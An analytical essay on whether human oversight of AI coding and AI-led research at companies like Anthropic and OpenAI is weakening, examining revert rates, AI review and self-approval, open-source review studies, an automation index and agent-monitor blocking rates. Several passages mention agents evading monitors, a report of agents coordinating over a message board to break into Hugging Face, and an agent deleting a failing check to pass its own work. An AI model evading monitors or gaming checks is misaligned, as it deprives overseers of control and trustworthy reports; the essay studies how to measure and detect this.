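From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

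The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team reverted 5% of 1,000 merged pull requests in June and 3% of 2,000 in September, the number of reverts would have risen from 50 to 60. With twice as many merges, the share reverted would have to fall by half to keep the number of reverts the same.

Better checking probably explains part of the fall in the share. 凤凰网 reports that AI review raised the proportion of pull requests with useful comments from 16% to 54%, and a team that finds more bugs before merging has fewer changes to revert afterward. But the fall could have other causes. An anonymous blogger, claudenews (2026), suggests in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* that the team may have given agents easier work, or may have switched off some faulty features instead of reverting the code.

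The share of pull requests that the team reverts also depends on their size. If an agent splits one large change into four pull requests and one is faulty, the team reverts a quarter of its pull requests instead of all of them, even though the code is the same.

In general, a revert happens only if a change has a fault, someone notices it and the team decides to undo the change:

*share reverted = share with faults × chance of noticing × chance of reverting*

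If 10% of changes have faults, people notice half of the faulty changes, and the team reverts 80% of those, it reverts 4% of all changes. If people noticed only 30% of the faulty changes, the team would revert 2.4%. The share reverted would fall by 40% even though the code was no better, and the team would know less about it. Severe faults would still cause incidents, which are harder to overlook.

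### Can Claude check Claude?

Anthropic found in June that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That is a good reason to add AI review but a weaker reason to remove human review, because the company looked only at bugs its engineers had already missed, and AI review would still have missed about two-thirds of those. Suppose human reviewers catch 70 of 100 bugs and the other 30 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches 10 of those 30 is clearly useful, but nobody has tested whether it would also catch the 70.

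According to paddo, the team now turns every past incident into a test for its reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if its score on these tests improves. This is more than many teams do to evaluate their human reviewers. Still, a reviewer can improve its score just by getting better at catching the kinds of fault people have already found.

Using several agents helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of five agents has a one-in-three chance of spotting a certain bug, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will spot it 87% of the time. If all five have the same blind spots, the chance stays at one in three. The vote that follows reduces false alarms but can't recover a bug that every agent missed, because the voting agents judge only the bugs that others have reported.

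paddo objects that every reviewer in the team's process is Claude, and has some evidence that this matters. In tests on real changes, models tended to repeat their own mistakes. One Claude model failed the same two checks in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time. The developer also had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude had missed and then confirmed. One bug would have let a user read another user's files.

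The developer admits that these numbers are rough. The 29 reviews covered only about 10 changes, and 12 of those reviews were of a single pull request. Claude had reviewed at a medium effort setting, and some of the bugs entered the code after its review. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so adding another model also creates work. The evidence still justifies trying a second company's model on important changes, since doing so costs little.

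Neither a second model nor a vote replaces a person with undocumented knowledge. Experienced programmers quoted by 凤凰网 say AI review is good at finding bugs it can trace through the code, but in old, complicated systems it still misses problems between services that people know about only from having run into them.

### Did a human read the code?

Wang and colleagues prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is best suited to catch it. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy.

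They are right that we can conclude little from the mere fact that a human read the code. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced the launch of its automated reviewer in March, Anthropic said customers had told it that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". Older research also suggests that approval alone is not enough. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh and colleagues, 2014) studied three open-source projects and found that parts of the software tended to have more faults after release when their changes got little review or when reviewers contributed little to the discussion.

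A weakness of their alternative question is that someone has to think of what could go wrong. Osmani acknowledges that many tests cover only what their writer thought might fail. Property tests reduce the problem. A programmer states a rule that should always hold, such as that an account balance never becomes negative, and a program tries thousands of inputs to break it. But someone still has to think of the rule. A person reading code sometimes notices a problem they weren't looking for, though a hurried reader is less likely to.

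Wang and colleagues say that finding bugs is only half of the purpose of review, and that the other half is building shared context and understanding of the codebase across the team. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers and managers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for review, but that the reviews were less about defects than they expected. The reviews also spread knowledge, kept people aware of each other's work and produced better solutions. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* describes how teams used to learn how a system fit together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. If AI reviewers take over the reading, the code may have fewer bugs, but teams may stop learning this way.

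### Does anyone need to understand the whole?

According to InfoQ, the team has also argued that nobody needs a complete mental model of the codebase. In a narrow sense this has long been true. Large programs are too big for one person to know in full, so engineers know their own parts and ask colleagues about the rest.

This arrangement works only if somebody knows each part. If a program has ten parts and five engineers each understand four of them, every part can have two engineers who understand it, even though nobody understands the whole program. If the engineers come to rely on Claude's explanations and each now understands only one part, it is still true that "nobody has a complete mental model", but at least five parts now have nobody who can tell whether Claude's explanation is right.

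claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, asks how the team would detect a confident error when Claude both writes the code and explains it. Tests can settle some of these cases, because running code either behaves as described or doesn't. They are less useful for questions about why a safeguard exists or what would happen if someone removed it. Comprehension audits, in which engineers have to explain the code without AI help, would measure the loss directly.

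A team's revert rate would probably not reveal that the team was losing its knowledge of the code, because reverting a change doesn't require understanding it. The rate could stay low for months while the team's knowledge declined. The loss would become visible when something broke that Claude could not explain or repair. Even then, the incident count would rise by only one, while the important change would be in how long people took to recover.

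Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. That could mean Claude makes fewer mistakes, people notice fewer of them, or both. The company's measure of success in coding sessions can't fully separate these explanations, because Claude itself judges whether a session succeeded.

Faults that no test checks for are just as hard to see in these figures. The bug that exposed other users' files could have gone unnoticed until someone exploited it. At an AI company, a change might make the software that monitors agents record slightly less, and no customer would complain.

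A team could look for such faults by having engineers carefully read a random sample of the changes that merged without human approval. If they read 300 and find no serious fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those changes have one that a careful reader would spot. Nearly 100 of every 10,000 changes could still have such a fault. The sample would also show whether the classifier puts dangerous changes in the low-risk group, and the engineers would learn something about the code by reading it.

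### New approval rules at the same share

Anthropic and GitHub loosened their rules on who may approve code in 2026. When Anthropic released its automated reviewer in March, it said that people should approve pull requests. The tool's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, said that its findings "don't approve or block your PR". In September, GitHub let its AI tool, Copilot, approve pull requests, according to KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026). By October, the Claude Code team was letting low-risk changes merge without human approval. On November 23, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude could approve customers' pull requests where a team's policy allowed it.

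Claude wrote about 90% of the team's code in both October and mid-November. According to 凤凰网, Boris Cherny now uses Claude Ship all day to get his code reviewed and released. Claude was already writing 100% of his code, so its share could not rise when he handed over this work too.

Some users objected to the new rules. One complained on Reddit that people had been checking Claude's code because they didn't trust Claude to review itself, and that the solution was now to let it do so. As a safeguard, Anthropic doesn't let the agent that repairs a pull request approve or merge it, so the agent can't delete a failing check and then pass its own work. Claude also reads the approval policy only from the main version of the codebase, so nobody can loosen the rules in the same change they want approved.

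But the customer product allows much weaker oversight than the Claude Code team describes for itself. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the guide to the feature, warns of several ways a change can merge without an independent human check. The author can count as the one person a policy requires, and if the policy requires nobody, code written by a bot can merge without any person having seen it. If GitHub's own rules require one approval, Claude's can satisfy them. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the team requires a passing review.

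Anyone who uses approvals to measure human control has to check whether a person or Claude gave them. If a company let Claude approve changes, the share of merged changes approved by a person could fall from 100% to 40% while the company still reported that every merged change had been approved.

A shift away from human approval may be harmless if it affects only spelling corrections. The blogger claudenews worries that the category of "low-risk" changes may quietly grow. The best way to find out is for Anthropic to publish, each month, the proportion of changes that need approval from no person, one person or two, with examples of each. At present, outsiders can rely only on Anthropic's account of how its team applies the rules. An assessor with access to the repository could count human approvals directly. For teams that use Claude Approvals, the assessor could also read the history of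 the policy file, which records every change to the rules and when it took effect.

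## Open-source AI projects: does human review fall where AI writes more?

Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of how its staff review code, but open-source projects publish their review records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mainly proposes testing whether AI researchers understand their own work, but it also uses these public records to compare human review of pull requests with and without signs of AI.

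The study covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI, which together merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. The baseline is the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the study period runs from October 2025 to June 2026. Only reviews and comments from the first eight weeks after submission count, so older pull requests don't show more review just because they have had more time to receive it.

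### Finding the AI-written pull requests

GitHub does not record whether a person or an AI wrote a line, so Bodkin and colleagues looked for three kinds of trace. Some tools add a signature footer to their commits, such as "Generated with Claude Code". Some agents, such as Devin, open pull requests from their own accounts. Others work on branches whose names start with a standard prefix, such as "codex/".

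Branch names are the weakest evidence of AI origin. In samples of pull requests with no other trace of AI, the researchers could confirm an AI origin for 95% of the "codex/" branches but only 42% of the "claude/" ones. Excluding the doubtful branches hardly changes AI's share of submitted pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, which was 16.8% with them and 16.7% without.

The true share is probably much higher than 17%. AI use leaves no trace when a developer accepts suggestions in an editor or commits an AI-written change by hand. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool does not add a signature by default, and squashing commits can erase signatures.

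Asking developers to disclose their use of AI does not reliably show how much code AI wrote. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight widely used scientific Python projects, all of which ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, only 4.6% of 2026 pull requests carried a disclosure. In another project, half of the commits carried one, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with disclosures. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that developers often mention AI tools but rarely say that AI wrote part of the code.

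### Did anyone review the change?

Bodkin and colleagues count a merged pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author submitted a formal review, even an approval with no comment.

The study puts *fleet operators*, accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any quarter, or about five per working day, in a separate group. Only 42 accounts qualified. At the pace Boris Cherny reported in January, more than 20 pull requests a day, a developer would reach 300 in under three weeks. But the definition is based only on volume, and some of these accounts may run ordinary scripts with no AI. Fleet accounts already existed in early 2024.

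| | No AI detected | AI detected | Fleet accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | 77% | none found | 49% |
| Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| The same, with projects weighted by contributors | 78% | 78% | 44% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | 4.0 | none found | 1.8 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

People reviewed close to 80% of the pull requests without detected AI throughout the study. The rate for those with detected AI was usually lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so it may not mean that people check AI's work less often.

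In an invented example, a project with 90 regular contributors and another with 10 each merge 100 AI-written pull requests. People review 80 of them in the large project and 60 in the small one. Counting every pull request equally gives a review rate of 70%, but weighting each project by its number of regular contributors gives 78%. In the real data, the lower review rate for AI-written code likewise seems to come from projects that merge many AI-written pull requests per contributor.

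Fleet accounts differ from other accounts far more than AI-written pull requests differ from other pull requests. The review rate for fleet accounts' pull requests fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% in 2026. Part of this fall reflects a change in which projects were active, since the rate fell only to about 40% among the 332 repositories active in every quarter. When weighted by contributors, the rate did not clearly fall, but the estimates are very uncertain because there are so few accounts.

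Based on the monthly counts that Bodkin and colleagues publish, people reviewed 76% of all merged pull requests in early 2024 and 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Without the fleet accounts, the figure is 77% in both periods, even though the share of the remaining pull requests with detected AI rose from zero to about a fifth. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from fleet accounts, whose share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%.

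So whether a person reviews a change depends more on who submits it and how much they submit than on whether it shows signs of AI. A project's review rate could fall sharply because one account began merging hundreds of changes, with or without AI.

The amount of unreviewed code can also grow while the review rate stays steady. By the same counts, the projects merged about 12,000 pull requests without human review in early 2024 and about 45,500 in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the increase came from more projects being active, but people now depend on all of that code.

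### How much did reviewers comment?

The review rate treats a two-hour examination and a two-second approval alike. As a rough measure of review depth, Bodkin and colleagues count the comments that people other than the author attach to particular lines:

*comment rate = human comments on lines ÷ thousands of lines changed*

Among merged pull requests that a person reviewed, the number of comments per line had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early-2024 level where AI was detected and to 46% where it was not. AI-written changes received fewer comments per line, but looking only at them would miss most of the decline.

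The comment rate can fall because reviewers write less or because changes get bigger. The published totals show that both happened. In early 2024, a reviewed pull request had an average of 366 lines and 1.45 comments. In June 2026, those without detected AI averaged 603 lines and 1.10 comments, while those with AI averaged 772 lines and 1.11 comments. For the pull requests without detected AI:

*(1.10 ÷ 1.45) × (366 ÷ 603) = 0.76 × 0.61 = 0.46*

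The number of comments per pull request fell by about a quarter in both groups. The rest of the decline, and the whole difference between the groups, came from the size of the pull requests. Reviewers wrote as many comments on AI-written pull requests as on others, but the AI-written ones were longer.

The decline is real even though the pull requests are larger. If reviewers write the same number of comments on twice as much code, each line probably gets less thought. But much of the additional code may not need review. The researchers count automatically generated files and copied libraries, with only a cap of 20,000 total lines per pull request, so a few huge changes of this kind can raise the average a lot. Median sizes, or totals without generated files, would show how much of the decline matters.

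Comments are an imperfect measure of attention because a reviewer can study a change for an hour and find nothing to say. Outside the fleet accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests had any comments on particular lines. A project could also easily raise its comment rate by asking reviewers to comment more on spelling.

### Hidden AI on both sides

Some pull requests counted as "without AI" contain undetected AI-written code, which makes the comparison less reliable. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors with detected AI use tripled their quarterly code output, but those without detected use also increased theirs to 2.3 times its earlier level, which suggests that undetected use is common.

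If developers' hidden AI-written pull requests get the same treatment as the detected ones, the mixture shrinks any real difference:

*observed gap = true gap × (1 − share of hidden AI in the comparison group)*

If half of the comparison group were AI-written, an observed gap of 8 points would mean a true gap of 16. This strengthens the case that reviewers treat AI-written code differently. But hidden AI use can't easily explain why the gap disappears when projects are weighted by contributors, because it would erase a real gap only if the whole comparison group were AI-written. Hidden AI use could explain why comments fell in both groups, in which case AI would have caused more of the decline than the comparison suggests.

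Reviewers use AI too. Bodkin and colleagues exclude accounts they recognize as bots, but a person can ask a chatbot to read a change and then post its comments or approve the change on its advice. The records would show a human review, so human attention may have fallen further than the records indicate. On the other hand, an AI reviewer that openly points out small mistakes leaves people with less to comment on, so the comment rate would fall even if they read just as carefully.

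### Do other studies agree?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI authorship makes little difference to whether people take part in reviews. The study compared 9,616 pull requests by AI agents with 5,574 by people in the same repositories. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. These rates are far below the 80% in the AI projects, partly because the study counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it.

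They found a larger difference in what people wrote. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Giving such instructions is a form of control, but it does not show that the person has evaluated the code, and a simple comment count includes both instructions and evaluations.

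Human review of agents' pull requests also became more common over time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 2,860 repositories for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. Agents wrote more code during these months, so people reviewed a larger share of a growing amount of AI-written work.

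But the reviewer was often the person who had asked the agent for the code. Averaged across projects, that person was the only human to examine 40.1% of agents' merged pull requests, while 21.5% of merged pull requests written by humans were examined only by their author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the conclusion about independent review depends on how one regards the agent. If the agent is the author, the person who gave it the task provides an independent check. If it is a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and independent review has declined sharply.

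The same ambiguity affects the AI projects' 71%, because whether a developer's check of AI-written code counts as review by someone else depends on which account opened the pull request. The check counts when Devin opens the pull request from its own account and the person who assigned the task reviews it, but not when a developer submits Claude Code's work from a personal account after checking it.

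Studies differ on whether agents' pull requests draw fewer comments than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments on average than human ones. Devin's drew the most and Codex's the fewest. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. These findings can all be true if many of the agents' pull requests receive no comments while a minority lead to long discussions. The results also depend on which agents a study includes.

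The best evidence of declining attention comes from following the same reviewers over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over a similar period, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the change. However, the agents may have improved, and the study did not directly measure code quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience.

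This kind of loss of attention would not show up in a review rate, because a reviewer who stops reading carefully still submits a review.

### A company where AI's share rose to 90%

Open-source projects differ from company codebases because volunteers can ignore a pull request and contributors may have reasons to hide their use of AI. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had access to the private records of a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year.

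Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Over the same period, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. At this company, the rising share of AI-written pull requests was therefore an accurate warning sign of declining human review.

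Yet when He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The volume of work explains the decline better. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and sent most of the additional work to AI reviewers. AI helped produce that volume, so its share of authorship rose as human review fell, but hiring more reviewers could have prevented the decline without lowering AI's share.

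The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, so the company's usual figures showed little sign that people were checking less. The company's records are confidential, so other researchers can't verify its review counts, whereas anyone can repeat the GitHub studies.

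## Who leads the work: Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

Pull requests record only work that ends in a code change. Building a new model also involves choosing experiments, watching training runs and interpreting results, and people can hand any of these tasks to AI without it showing in the review records. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that covers this work too. It rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does and how much direction people give it. Anthropic also published measures of how it oversees its AI agents and divides its computing power. It plans to publish these measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

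### Epoch AI's scale

Anthropic took its rating scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Denain, Kwon and Ho. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks for computer researchers are too broad to show what AI has taken over, so Denain, Kwon and Ho listed more than sixty tasks that people do at AI companies. They rated from 0 to 5 how far they thought current AI automated each one. For each level, the table adds an invented example in which a training run has crashed.

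| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | An engineer reads the logs alone |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The engineer asks what an error message means |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI searches the logs and suggests causes |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | AI runs the tests that the engineer chooses and drafts a repair |
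| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises | The engineer asks AI to fix the crash, then approves the repair |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, repairs the code and restarts the run |

Epoch AI defines "leads" as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask". The person still corrects the AI along the way and approves its output, so every task at this level has a human supervisor by definition. If the supervisor approves everything without reading it, the work is autonomous in practice, but someone rating it by the official procedure would still give it a 4.

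Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings quite subjective, and levels 3 and 4 are especially hard to tell apart. If an engineer asks Claude to fix a crash and rejects its first two ideas, Claude might be leading the task under the engineer's supervision, or collaborating under the engineer's close direction.

An Anthropic experiment shows how much people can still have to do when AI leads the research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work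 and about $18,000 of compute.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Those choices gave people a good deal of control over the project but could not guarantee a useful result, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

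By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Between 64% and 74% was therefore at "collaborates", where people still made the decisions and put the pieces together.

The index recorded a change in how people worked that the share of AI-written code could hardly have shown. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in January, yet people were still leading more than 99% of the research and development work a month later. By August, Claude led about a quarter of that work, but the share of AI-written code had little room left to rise because it was already above 80% in May.

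The change may have been more gradual than a rise from 1% to 26% suggests, because a task counts as AI-led only once it reaches a threshold. Suppose AI's role in 100 similar tasks grows from 3.4 to 3.6 on a finer version of the scale. If graders round to whole numbers, the AI-led share jumps from 0% to 100%. The company's speed has changed much less than the index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that development was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

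The percentage also depends on how the categories are weighted. If Claude led 98 of the 378 most detailed categories, its share would be 26% with every category weighted equally. If those 98 took up a tenth of the staff's working hours, its share would be 10% when weighted by hours. If they included most of the work on the training objective, either figure would understate Claude's influence on the next model. Splitting one AI-led category into four would also raise the equally weighted share without any change in the work. Two companies that used the same scale with different task lists therefore could not compare their results.

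A task list also goes out of date. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list based on human work would miss. Sampling Slack messages has a similar limitation because it overrepresents work that people discuss. If agents take over a task so completely that nobody mentions it any more, the task could disappear from the sample when it should be raising the index.

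### What the monitors block

A person supervising an AI-led task sees only part of what the agents do, so Anthropic also measures how well automated monitors watch them. According to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, about 30,000 agents were running at once in August on the company's most-used agent platform alone. Monitors there covered 100% of the agents' actions.

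One monitoring system checks actions before agents carry them out and can block or change them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this system blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system checks completed work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the most urgent go to people.

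People could not do this job by themselves. At one second per decision, reading a billion decisions would take about 1,700 people working full time for a month. But much depends on the monitors' judgment, since only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person. If the system ranks a serious case below the top 50, people may never see it.

It would be easy to read the low blocking rate as a sign that the agents almost always behave well. But the rate combines the agents' behavior with the monitor's accuracy:

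*share blocked = share dangerous × chance of catching them + share harmless × false-alarm rate*

The same blocking rate can occur under strong or weak control. Twenty thousand blocks in a billion decisions could mean that agents attempted 20,000 dangerous actions and the monitor stopped them all. They could also mean that agents attempted 200,000 and the monitor missed nine-tenths of them, in which case control is far weaker. Or the agents may have attempted none, and the monitor may have blocked one in every 50,000 harmless actions by mistake.

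A falling rate would be just as hard to interpret. The agents might have become safer, or they might have become better at avoiding the monitor. Engineers might also have made the monitor less strict because false alarms were slowing them down. Or agents could be taking more harmless actions, such as opening files, which would lower the rate even if the number of dangerous actions stayed the same.

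The blocking rate shows that the system is running and sometimes intervenes, which a policy document could not show. To estimate how much the monitor misses, a company can plant dangerous actions and count how many it stops. Suppose it stops 900 of 1,000 planted actions, and nearly all of its 20,000 ordinary blocks are correct. Agents would have attempted about 22,000 dangerous actions, and about 2,200 would have got through. More would have got through if real misbehavior is harder to spot than the planted kind. 박정환 lists the detection rate for known misbehavior and independent attempts to fool the monitor among the things outsiders would need to verify this measure.

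Even an accurate monitor can miss danger spread over many actions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated over a message board, and a monitor that judged each message separately might have found little to block.

### Compute for safety research

Anthropic's third measure is about resources. Between July 13 and July 20, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Within AI-led research and development, safety research's share was 12%.

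These two figures imply that AI leads a larger share of the company's safety research than of its other research, at least when measured by compute. For example, if AI-led work used 30 of every 100 units of compute, safety would account for 3.6 of those 30 units and 6 of the 100. AI would therefore lead 60% of safety research but only 28% of everything else. Large training runs that people direct may explain much of this difference. The difference still matters for control, because people rely on safety research to judge whether they can trust the AI.

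IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers its compute figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers. Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% figure does not measure safety's share of the effort.

The share can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a lab uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety and then starts a training run that needs another 100, safety's share falls to 3%, even though the safety researchers have as much compute as before. A single week is too short to average out such changes. As a measure of control, the compute share is the weakest of Anthropic's three, because it shows how much of its compute a company uses for safety research, not whether anyone acts on the findings.

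### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), eleven days before Anthropic. The company announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This system would probably fall around level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale, depending on how much direction the tasks need. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

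OpenAI mainly measures how much its researchers use agents. Its research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June, agents were still doing less than people. But The Rundown AI notes that agent-workdays measure how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce.

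Researchers also vary widely around the average. By mid-August, the median researcher using coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. So the people whose agents do the most work may each have far more to supervise than the average researcher does.

Agents are doing more work, but people are still involved in longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human an estimated four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. But Fortune (2026) describes them as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. The difference matters because an agent may finish in minutes a task that would take a person all day.

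Counting only successful tasks can distort the intervention rate. Suppose people step in on 50 of 100 tasks and 40 of those succeed, while 30 of the other 50 succeed. People then step in on half of all tasks but on 40 of the 70 successful ones, or 57%. OpenAI's success charts also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. Someone might have needed to step in on those tasks and didn't.

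Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. This change would also be hard to capture in any of these numbers. The researchers probably get help faster, but the specialists lose a regular chance to hear what others are building and what keeps going wrong.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. They include the cost of agent use compared with human labor, how researchers spend their time, and the numbers of experiments and changed lines of code. Most of these measures help people judge how fast AI research is moving. The intervention rate is more useful for questions about control, but it is easy to misread.

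### When people intervene less

Anthropic reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

Like reverts, corrections can become rarer because people catch fewer mistakes. Suppose that at first 74% of sessions contain mistakes and engineers correct them all. Later, engineers correct mistakes in only 24% of sessions. Claude may now be making mistakes in just 24% of sessions, with engineers still catching them all. Or Claude may be making mistakes in 40% of sessions and engineers may be catching only 60% of those, which also gives 24% but leaves unnoticed mistakes in 16% of all sessions.

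Inattention is unlikely to explain most of Claude's improvement. If Claude had not improved at all, engineers would now have to miss about two-thirds of the mistakes they used to catch, and the Claude judge would have to miss them too. Claude also improved on tests that did not depend on anyone stepping in. In one, models had to speed up a program that trains a small AI model while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

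There is also some evidence that Claude's judgment has improved. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that was shown how the session ended rated the best model's suggestion above the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result does not show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general. But it does suggest that better judgment justifies some of the fall in corrections.

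Still, reviewers can become less attentive while the AI improves. Yu and colleagues found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests approved more of them and commented less over time. When an AI makes fewer mistakes, checking its work becomes less rewarding, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. Anthropic also warns that changes in workload cause short-term swings in its success rates.

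Engineers may correct the AI less often because it makes fewer mistakes or because they are paying less attention. A company could tell which by planting known mistakes in some sessions, with safeguards to keep them out of the product. If engineers caught 90% of the planted mistakes in January and 60% in June, they would be paying less attention, even if the AI had also improved. If they still caught 90% in June, a fall in ordinary corrections would suggest that the AI was making fewer mistakes.

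### How well the index tracks control

The index is more sensitive than the authorship share to people handing over whole tasks. But it does not register supervisors becoming careless, because an AI-led task stays at level 4 whether its supervisor spends an hour on the result or five seconds. The share at exactly level 4 could even fall as control weakened, if tasks moved to level 5, so companies should report the share at "leads" or above.

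The index can also rise when control has not fallen. If Claude takes the lead on well-tested tools that engineers can switch off in minutes, the index goes up, but people may understand, direct and stop the work just as well as before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore treat the extent of automation and its effect on oversight as separate questions, and the 26% measures only the extent of automation.

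As with the authorship share, a company could have reasons to want a high or a low number. For Anthropic, a high number also supports Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. To make its work look less automated, a company could have a person click "approve" at the end of an autonomous task, which would turn a 5 into a 4 without adding real oversight.

Having Claude rate how much Anthropic depends on Claude adds another problem, because the grader may accept another Claude's account of who did the work or mistake a confident report for a finished task. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a related experiment with an automated grader that had closely matched human graders on earlier AI models. The grader gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, where human graders found 6.25%, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, where they found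 8.33%, though it ranked the models correctly.

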